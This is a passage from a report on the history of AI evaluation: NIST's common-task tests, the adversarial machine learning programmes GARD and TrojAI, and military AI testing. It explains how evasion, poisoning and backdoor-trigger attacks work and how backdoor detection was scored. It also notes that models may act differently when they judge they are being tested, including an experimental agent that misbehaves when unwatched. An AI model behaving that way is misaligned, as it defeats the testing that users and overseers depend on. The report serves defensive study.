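In March 1987 three people each spoke 30 sentences live to the systems at BBN and Carnegie Mellon. According to Pallett, the live tests that year gave error rates similar to those on the recordings, but higher than some laboratories got with practised speakers in demonstrations. A sponsor who had seen only the demonstrations would have overestimated the technology.

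NIST was also open about mistakes, including its own. Pallett admits that the Bureau had picked test sentences in the order people recorded them rather than at random, although speakers tended to read carefully at first and more casually later. After a March 2000 test of telephone speech, a bug turned up in one of BBN's entries. NIST (2000) kept the faulty result, labeled it as faulty, and added the corrected runs beside it.

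NIST was independent of the teams it evaluated but less independent of DARPA, which supported its work and had a large say in the tasks. The scores could show which team had done best at what DARPA wanted. By the late 1990s, some researchers were asking whether DARPA wanted the right thing, which the scores could not show.

### What a good score leaves out

The most thorough critic was the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she accepted that the tests had improved the technology but argued that they left out the people who use it. For example, someone searching an archive of recordings does not need a perfect transcript. Search engines usually ignore word order and words like "the", so many of the errors counted in the word error rate do not affect the results. Once the transcripts are fairly good, improving the search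 method helps more than improving the transcripts.

Search tests have a similar limitation. If the fifth and tenth documents in a list contain almost the same useful paragraph, TREC counts both as relevant, even though a reader who has seen the fifth learns little from the tenth. Belz's *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* extends the criticism to NIST's translation and summarising tests, arguing that no one can tell which system is better for a task until the task's purpose is stated.

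Some tasks have no single right answer. A sentence has many good translations, so DARPA's translation tests relied on judges who graded accuracy and fluency, and on comprehension questions about the translated text. Sparck Jones pointed out that the grades still depend on use, since a translation good enough for deciding whether to read a document may be useless for a contract. DARPA's tests of message understanding avoided the problem by narrowing the task. Sundheim (1992), who ran the tests for the Navy, explains in *Message Understanding* that "understanding" has no well-defined output, so the evaluators had systems extract who did what, where and when. The evaluators could score these facts, but this was not quite what they had set out to measure. AI safety has the same difficulty, since there is no agreed specification for a safe model.

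NIST has tried to make its evaluations reflect real use again. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out tests in which people try to provoke failures and assessors consider the effects in a particular setting. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build evaluations around their own needs. These approaches are closer to real use, but organisations that run different tests cannot easily compare their results, and that comparability was part of what made the speech tests persuasive.

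General-purpose models learn from much of the public internet, so a model may well have seen any published test, a problem that was minor in 1988. Keeping the test secret helps only until someone uses it. The tester then has to send the questions to the developer's computers, or the developer has to hand over a valuable model to run on the tester's. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make proprietary benchmarks more trustworthy.

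The speech recognisers of 1988 had no way to treat a test sentence differently from an ordinary one, but a present-day model may infer from an artificial scenario that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it otherwise would. Sequestering the test data does not prevent this, even if secrecy is perfect. The change in behaviour matters a lot if the test is supposed to show how often the model misbehaves, but hardly at all if the test measures skill and the model is performing as well as it can.

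### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026 NIST announced a new platform for the common-task method, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs it, separately from the Center's tests of frontier models. Under the published plan (NIST 2026), data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how well leading models do on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others. NIST publishes the scores with the models' names and a measure of uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive but unclassified material.

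The platform opened with three image-interpretation tests and results for a single unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. NIST names "task champions" for each test in its specifications, including NIST scientists for the first two, so the initial data seem to come largely from NIST and people close to it.

| Test | Material | The model's task | Example model's score (lower is better) | Best score for a fixed answer |
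|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images of electrical measurements | Give the probabilities of no dot, one dot or two | 0.27 | 0.22 or less |
| Human genome | 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data | Decide whether all the listed variants are correct | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Decide whether they show an emergency | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The last column, derived from NIST's formulas, gives the score of a program that ignores the image and always gives the same answer. The example model did worse than this program on two of the three tests.

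Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. According to NIST's 2026 specification, an algorithm labelled the images and four experts checked the labels. The score is the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. A program that always gave each possibility a probability of one third would score at most 0.22. A model that always put all its probability on one answer would score 0.27 if it was right about 60 per cent of the time, far more often than chance. The example model may therefore have been right more often than chance but scored worse because it was overconfident.

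The genome result is harder to excuse. Under NIST's specification, the score for that test is the average of the rate at which a model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones, so random guessing gives 0.50. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome, but that alone should not make a model perform worse than chance.

In the public safety test, actors followed scripts and people labelled the videos. The model's score of 0.07 was very good, but it is not clear what error rates it represents. NIST's 2026 specification penalises a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency and assumes that only 1 per cent of cases are emergencies, which gives false alarms a weight of 1,980 relative to misses. If the specification is correct, a single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the model must have raised none and missed about 7 per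 cent of emergencies. But NIST may have printed the two penalties the wrong way round, since penalising misses more heavily would make more sense for an emergency service.

NIST warns in the FAQs against expecting these scores to carry over to new data and tasks. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, which might allow some generalisation.

Recruiting developers may be harder than building the tests. DARPA's teams took part because DARPA was paying them. AITE relies on volunteers, and a leading company that enters risks a poor public score for information it could partly get from its own tests. The platform may appeal more to agencies with unusual data. NIST plans to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified operational data, so a mission agency could have commercial models tested on its own work without giving the companies the data. None of the first three tests covers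 misuse or models that act against their users' wishes, but an agency could supply one that does.

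## Adversarial machine learning, from defence programmes to NIST, 2018–2026

Most of the tests NIST ran for DARPA and IARPA measured how well a system worked when nobody was trying to make it fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on AI models and defences against them. University and company researchers started the field. In 2013, for instance, a group from Google and elsewhere found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier misidentify a photograph. DARPA and IARPA announced large programmes on the subject in 2019, and NIST later issued civilian guidance and free software for it.

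A driverless car that reads road signs can illustrate the main attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model. In an example from DARPA (2019), a model took a visually altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would have read it correctly. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the model's training, for example by adding mislabelled pictures to the data. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, or trojan. If the training data include a few stop signs with a yellow square on them, each labelled as a speed limit, the model may learn to read ordinary signs correctly but misread any stop sign with a yellow square. The buyer will miss this in testing unless the tests include such a square, and the attacker can trigger the error later by putting a yellow sticky note on a stop sign.

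### GARD and the defences that failed

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against evasion, most of which were later broken. That year Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and a seventh in part. Attackers usually follow a classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. The seven defences made the gradient useless to attackers, but attackers could still use other methods to find images that the classifier got wrong.

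DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme sought a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams working on defences. According to DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research developed the test tools.

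GARD's test bed, Armory, tests a defence in set scenarios so that other researchers can repeat the evaluation. It can use attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that IBM released in 2018, before GARD began. For another product, APRICOT, MITRE staff took about 1,000 photographs in public places of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. Google Research contributed "test dummies", sample defences that each represent a common idea, for researchers to practise breaking.

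Practice was necessary because a failed attack can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak, and people who have just invented a defence have little incentive to find out which. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test in which researchers build a near-copy of their defence with a known weakness planted in it, then run the original attack on the copy. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence is strong. Of 13 published defences, 11 had relied on evaluations that failed this test.

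DARPA published the tools in December 2021, while GARD was still running. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said the agency had also given some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek called the programme's defences state of the art, but in 2024 even the best published defence on a standard test with small pictures failed on about a quarter of the attacked images. GARD's test equipment was probably more durable than its defences.

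### How TrojAI tested backdoor detectors

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, sought software that could examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it had a backdoor. IARPA wanted this because an agency that downloads a model or buys one from a contractor usually cannot inspect the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of four teams, led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Several universities joined them. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

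NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. For the early rounds, they pasted traffic signs onto street photographs, added a coloured polygon to some of the signs, changed the labels on those signs and trained a classifier on the images. They also put the polygon on other types of sign and left those labels correct, so the model had to learn to misread only one type of sign when the polygon was present. Some later triggers worked only in a certain place or colour. Others tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, which caused problems for detectors that assumed a trigger was a small patch.

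The clean models needed as much care as the backdoored ones, because a badly trained model's consistent mistakes can look like a backdoor, and so can ordinary weakness to evasion. The builders therefore made their models as accurate and as resistant to evasion as they reasonably could. They set aside another 28,235 models that were surplus or not good enough.

To enter, a team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needed, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container to a separate virtual machine, cut off the machine's internet access and ran the detector on models the team had never seen. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours. Because teams had no access to the test models, they could not inspect the models for triggers themselves and present the answers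 as the detector's. NIST also withheld a second set of models, the holdout set, to check whether teams were gradually fitting their detectors to the test set.

The original measure was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, its score for that model is

−ln *p* if the model has a backdoor, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean.

NIST averaged these scores over all the models, and lower was better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores about 0.693, and the first round's pass mark was half that, 0.3465. An output of 0.99 scores 0.01 if the model has a backdoor, but 4.61 if it is clean. A detector that always outputs 0.99 or 0.01 and is right nine times in ten would therefore average 0.47 and fail. If it made the same mistakes but output 0.9 or 0.1 instead, it would average 0.33 and pass.

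Teams soon learned to make their most confident probabilities less extreme, and the programme eventually switched its main measure to the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Four teams beat the first pass mark on the test set. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), only two of them, IceTorch and Perspecta, also beat it on the holdout set, with best scores of 0.22 and 0.28. The other two teams scored 0.40 and 0.41, but they may have missed the mark by chance, since there were only 100 holdout models and the margins of error were about 0.12.

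### Detection results

Most successful detectors used one of two methods. One of them, trigger inversion, takes each possible answer and searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give that answer on many different inputs. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change is probably a trigger. Academic researchers had published the idea before TrojAI began.

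Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. Software calculates statistics of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. This can be very quick, but it needs enough known examples of similar models.

NIST held 27 rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, including two on repairing models. For 19 of the detection rounds, the table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report for either method, along with that detector's cross-entropy. Other entries sometimes did better. In the first round, for example, IceTorch reached an AUC of 0.97 on the holdout set.

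| Round | Models inspected | Models in test set | AUC | Cross-entropy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 | Inversion |
| Aug 2020 | Image classifiers | 144 | 0.91 | 0.34 | Inversion |
| Dec 2020 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.92 | 0.32 | Inversion |
| Feb 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 | Inversion |
| Mar 2021 | Text: positive or negative opinion | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 | Inversion |
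| Apr 2021 | Text: positive or negative opinion | 480 | 0.94 | 0.26 | Inversion |
| May 2021 | Text: finding names | 384 | 0.92 | 0.30 | Inversion |
| Sep 2021 | Text: answering questions | 360 | 0.92 | 0.31 | Inversion |
| Jan 2022 | Text: several tasks | 420 | 0.92 | 0.33 | Inversion |
| Jul 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 | Inversion |
| Sep 2022 | Image classifiers | 216 | 0.99 | 0.10 | Weights |
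| Dec 2022 | Detectors of malicious PDFs | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 | Weights |
| Feb 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 | Inversion |
| Jul 2023 | Agents in a simple game | 238 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Weights |
| Aug 2023 | Text: answering questions | 240 | 0.97 | 0.25 | Weights |
| Aug 2023 | Agents in a harder game | 296 | 1.00 | 0.06 | Inversion |
| Nov 2023 | Detectors of malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 | Weights |
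| Feb 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | Weights |
| Apr 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 | Inversion |

These results look better than they are, because teams retuned their detectors for each round. When NIST tested the image detectors of 2020 and 2021 on other rounds, many that had done well in their own did poorly, although one team's detectors became more general over time. Changes in how long or how fast NIST had trained a model could also cause detection errors. Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was reliably better. On the object-detection models of February 2023, weight analysis reached only 0.75, while trigger inversion reached 0.93.

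The perfect score on language models warrants the most caution. There were only 12 test models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to find. NIST had trained them to respond to fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", so thoroughly that a backdoored model would often complete the phrase after seeing its first word. The test set included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a later experiment with 12 models whose backdoors all fell below that rate. They tried four detectors that had scored 1.00 on the original set, and the worst did no better than guessing. An attacker with many chances would be content with a backdoor that worked half the time. The same experiment on the smaller question-answering models of August 2023 lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the problem may be worse for larger models,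 though 12 models are too few to be sure.

Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned bad shortcuts. For instance, a classifier trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a buyer might still want to know about it.

In 2024 NIST asked teams to repair models with backdoors, since such a model may have cost a great deal to train. It scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the backdoor's success that the repair removed by the fraction of the model's normal performance that it kept, and called this score fidelity. For clean models it counted only the performance kept. An SRI method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. On language models, the best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66 per cent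 of the time on average after its repairs. An entry labelled with the name of NIST's example code scored 0.45.

The researchers also ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, though the detectors could have missed some.

### NIST's taxonomy and Dioptra

While NIST was running TrojAI's server, other NIST staff were trying to standardise the terms for attacks. Their main product, the report AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. In a purchase contract, for example, "secure against poisoning" means little until the parties agree whether the attacker can change the training data, the labels or the model itself.

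Apostol Vassilev of NIST wrote the first edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) with Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and with Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence. The report covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, along with attacks on chatbots. NIST calls it the 2023 edition, although it came out in January 2024.

For the 2025 edition, Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the Center joined the original four. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reorganised the part on generative AI, the field that had changed most. They grouped attacks on these systems into tampering with the supply chain of data and models, prompts that a user writes to get round a model's rules, and instructions that someone else hides in material the model reads. They also added a discussion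 of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. The taxonomy organises other people's research, most of it from universities and companies, and does not certify that any defence works. Writers of international standards have since used its terms.

Dioptra, NIST's test bed, lets a user run a chosen attack on a model, measure how far the model's performance falls, and repeat the test with a defence added. It records the settings and results so that others can reproduce the test. NIST released the software in 2022 and announced a new version in July 2024. Dioptra's early demonstrations used attacks from ART, so a civilian agency was using a library that IBM wrote and DARPA helped to develop. Dioptra overlaps a good deal with Armory, but Armory was for researchers comparing defences in GARD's scenarios, while NIST offers Dioptra to anyone who needs to assess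 a model, including companies and agencies without such specialists.

### DARPA's successors, SABER and AIQ

GARD's attacks took place mostly in simulations or carefully controlled physical tests. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail in dust or at a bad angle, or because the vehicle has other sensors. DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to find out which attacks still work in realistic military conditions. It is assembling a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, from several of the organisations it funds. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the targets include an off-road vehicle with cameras and lidar (laser ranging) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team has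 to consider several sensors together and can also use conventional hacking. How much it knows about the target varies across the exercises. SABER could therefore measure whether fooling a model actually stops a vehicle from doing its job, which GARD mostly could not. DARPA's public descriptions cover the plan but not the findings, which it may have good reason to keep secret.

The Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, which DARPA opened to proposals in June 2024, is more theoretical. Its manager, the mathematician Patrick Shafto, wants mathematical guarantees of what a model can do, because at present people can only test a model and hope it performs the same way in use. One group of teams develops the theory and another tests it on real models. The software company Kitware leads the testing under a $3.7 million contract, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for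 High-Stakes Settings* (2025), and is building an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET. DARPA also planned to work with NIST.

Statisticians can already offer a simple guarantee of this kind. If a model answers 1,000 questions drawn at random from a fixed population, its true success rate on that population is, with 95 per cent confidence, within about 4 percentage points of its score. But the guarantee doesn't hold for questions from a different population, and attackers choose unusual questions on purpose. AIQ would have to deal with that difference to be of much use for safety. In the summary of the 2026 conference talk *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto promised to take stock of the programme's first year and point out promising directions, but gave no figures. The summary still describes guarantees as the programme's aim, so it would be premature to plan a purchase around them.

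### What survived, and what applies to agents

Of the GARD tools, ART has fared best since the programme ended, probably because it never depended on DARPA alone. IBM gave the library to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in 2020. The Chief Digital and AI Office can adapt the other GARD tools for the armed forces, though a handover does not guarantee that anyone will update them as models change.

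TrojAI was harder to hand over because it needed a steady supply of new test models. NIST's list of rounds ends in December 2024. The models are still public, as are many of the rejects, which NIST says in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* may be too badly trained for their stated purpose. Reese and colleagues discuss the programme's commercial and governmental impact in their conclusions, but they name no agency that has put a detector into regular use. They had hoped to involve more outside researchers, and they thought TrojAI ended too soon, although other DARPA and IARPA programmes were preparing to continue the work.

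IARPA chose the programme's approach in 2019, when image classifiers were the obvious place to start. Suitable language models became available to the programme only in 2023, and it held its first round on them in April 2024, in its last year. The fixed end date stopped the research shortly after the most important problem had emerged, though such dates also keep research from drifting.

Much of the image work does not transfer directly to language models. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly and see whether the model's answer moves in the right direction, but a word can't be adjusted slightly in the same way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^15 possible triggers three pieces long, far too many to try one at a time. Some triggers are not fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that misbehaves only if it judges that no person is watching.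 They conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", although they had just reported perfect scores on these models.

The experience with failed defences transfers much better. The hidden instruction that fooled the office assistant was a prompt injection, which is closely related to evasion. *WARD* (2026) reports tests of defences for agents that browse the web, using attacks that adapt to the defence. Across 1,700 samples from 13 datasets, three existing defences often failed, while the new one, WARD, held up. However, the same team developed both WARD and the attack method used to test it. Many image defences failed once outsiders attacked them, so it would be wise to wait for independent tests. Agencies that evaluate agents can adopt GARD's practice of adapting each attack to the defence, as well as TrojAI's sealed tests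 with planted faults.

The need for a good backdoor detector has grown since IARPA set the problem in 2019. The Center faces much the same problem when it searches foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. Many of the models it has to examine are far bigger than TrojAI's largest, which had about 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

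## Military testing of AI, 2018–2026

GARD and TrojAI mostly tested models, but a commander needs to know whether an aircraft, its software and its crew can do a job together. The Defense Department has long tested weapons with that question in mind, and has been adapting the process to AI since about 2018, when it opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the armed forces.

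A surveillance drone might use an image recogniser to find mobile missile launchers. When the recogniser detects a likely launcher, it alerts an analyst on the ground, who checks the picture and decides whether to report it. The Defense Department's Project Maven, which began in 2017, applied image recognition to drone video in a broadly similar way.

### Two rounds of testing and an independent director

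Developmental testing comes first. It aims to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements, according to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the department. For the drone, engineers would check how many launchers the recogniser finds in an agreed set of pictures and whether it runs fast enough on the aircraft's computer. In operational testing, ordinary service members then use the whole system in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy, who may hide the launchers under netting or jam the radio link.

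Each military service runs its own operational tests and usually wants its new weapons to pass, so in 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian who approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The law requires presidents to choose the director for fitness alone, without regard to party (quoted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*). A major weapon must undergo operational testing before full production, but the director cannot stop the Defense Department from buying it after a bad result.

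In December 2024, the director's office issued rules for AI in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. Testers withhold the fourth from developers, much as NIST did for DARPA, and it includes unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. The manual requires testing the model as part of the whole system, but testing it by itself is optional. Testers must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong.

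Under the manual, programme managers must let military testers see the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers help write contracts that secure access to the trained model itself. The Center has no equivalent powers. The department can insist on this access because it is the customer, although a company with plenty of other buyers may still refuse the contract.

### Which numbers carry over

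Suppose a civilian laboratory tests the recogniser on 500 pictures with a launcher and 500 without. The recogniser finds 450 of the launchers and raises 25 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real launchers it finds, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 450 out of 475, or about 95 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all pictures it classifies correctly, is 92.5 per cent. The manual requires test plans to include all three measures.

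Now suppose the drone photographs 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 10 are launchers. If the recogniser is exactly as good as it was in the laboratory, it finds 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts are correct. The drop follows from the formula for precision, where *r* is recall, *f* is the false alarm rate and *q* is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers:

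precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

*q* was 0.5 in the laboratory and is 0.001 in service. The last column of the table includes the effect of an analyst who confirms 80 per cent of the correct alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Measure | Recogniser in the laboratory | Recogniser in service | Recogniser and analyst in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
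| Precision | 95% | 1.8% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% | 99.9% |

The recall and false alarm rate measured in the laboratory also apply in service if the pictures there resemble those in the test. Precision can differ in service, but anyone who can estimate *q* can recalculate it. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a recogniser that never raised an alert would also score 99.9 per cent.

Testing the model alone could not have produced the analyst's figures, and those figures may change with the workload. Checking the day's alerts at a minute each would take over eight hours, and by the end a tired analyst might dismiss real launchers. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes more generally that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

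An enemy will also try to make the pictures the drone takes in service differ from those in the test. Only a field test with realistic countermeasures can show how far recall falls, but field tests are expensive and therefore small. If the drone finds 18 of 20 launchers in the field, its true recall could be from about 68 to 99 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The laboratory result of 450 out of 500 gives a narrower range, about 87 to 93 per cent, but only for laboratory conditions. Testers need both kinds of test, and the manual tells them to use all relevant data, including the contractor's.

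The department then has to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate to find one more launcher. It can judge this for a known mission, but the Center cannot do so for a general-purpose model. A civilian laboratory could publish its scores, but the department would have good reason to classify the field results, because an enemy could learn from them which camouflage netting works. Outsiders would then be unable to check the results, just as they were unable to check the NSA's advice on DES.

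### The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 policy. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

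An unarmed version of the example drone falls outside the directive, even if its reports lead someone else to attack the wrong truck. If the drone carries missiles but an operator selects each target, it is semi-autonomous, so the directive's testing rules apply but it needs no special approval. If it can pick out a launcher and fire on it by itself, it needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

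Some autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden missile attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Congress increased its oversight of autonomous weapons in section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to the legal website Lawfare, the section gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis.

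The directive requires testers to run realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and to look for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

Scharre (2023), a CNAS researcher, noticed that the 2012 policy required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new policy requires it to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure anything about a model's behaviour in war. But officials who want the weapon also help decide how much confidence is sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new policy an inadequate response to the ethical,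 legal, accountability and security concerns about these weapons. Better testing could answer part of that criticism, but not the objection that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

### Tools and guidance, and how much came from NIST

A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine studied AI testing for the Air Force in 2023. It found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems and recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and served the whole Defense Department, did much of the later work on common testing methods.

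The office's main set of test tools is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of open-source software mostly for image models. One tool, from Kitware, alters pictures to simulate a different lens or a greater altitude. A tester could use it to estimate how the launcher recogniser's recall changes with height before paying for a flight. Another, IBM's HEART, adapts the ART attack library for military testers, so the department's own tools now include some of the work DARPA supported under GARD. The quality of these simulations depends on how well the tester guesses what the enemy will do, and DARPA's SABER programme is trying to improve on that guesswork with physical exercises.

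NIST has influenced military guidance, mostly indirectly. The Chief Digital and AI Office based its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of checklists and worksheets for AI projects, partly on NIST's risk management framework, and the manual on operational testing refers testers to that toolkit. The manual also recommends combinatorial testing, which NIST researchers did much to develop. This method is based on the idea that many failures need only two or three conditions to coincide. Ten conditions, such as fog or dusk, that can each be present or absent have 1,024 possible combinations, but a handful of well-chosen tests can cover every pair of conditions, including fog at dusk.

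Military methods are harder to find at NIST. DARPA chose many of the tasks NIST scored, but those were research contests rather than acceptance tests. NIST's ARIA plan, in which people try to provoke failures in a particular setting, looks a little like military operational testing. NIST may have arrived at this approach because it faced the same problem, rather than by borrowing from the military.

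The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the first round of testing for AI in general, but the manual on operational testing excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until suitable methods mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the launcher recogniser does. Yet in December 2025 the department gave its staff access to commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil. Staff can use these chatbots for many different jobs, so military testers now face the open-ended use that makes civilian testing difficult.

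### The cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and required it to drop its contractors within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

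Counts of the earlier staff differ, perhaps because some cover authorised posts and others cover people. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists figures that add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The department had therefore restored about a quarter of the lost posts within eight months. Most of the promised $300 million saving must have come from contracts and other spending, since dividing it among the 59 lost posts would give about $5 million each.

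The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversaw, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. By these figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), there were about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cut, nearly six just after it and about four by January 2026. The average understates the problem because expertise in one field, such as missile defence, is of limited use in another, such as submarines. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

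In October 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts to the Pentagon's test office "dangerous" (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025). In their August 2026 letter, they complained that the department had still not produced an analysis to justify the decision (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also pointed to a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, which staff feared the services might use to avoid operational testing. Only 15 of about 110 such projects were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. Congress had already responded in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

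On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO found the files still at their old addresses on 17 August and made its own copies available. The security argument is weak for these reports, because they were unclassified and had been public for years. They were also outsiders' main way to learn how the department's weapons had performed in testing, and the law requires an unclassified version each year.

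None of these cuts was aimed at AI. But a recognition system needs testing more often than a rifle because it changes with every software update, and the testing requires specialists who are hard to replace.

### The model-assessment team

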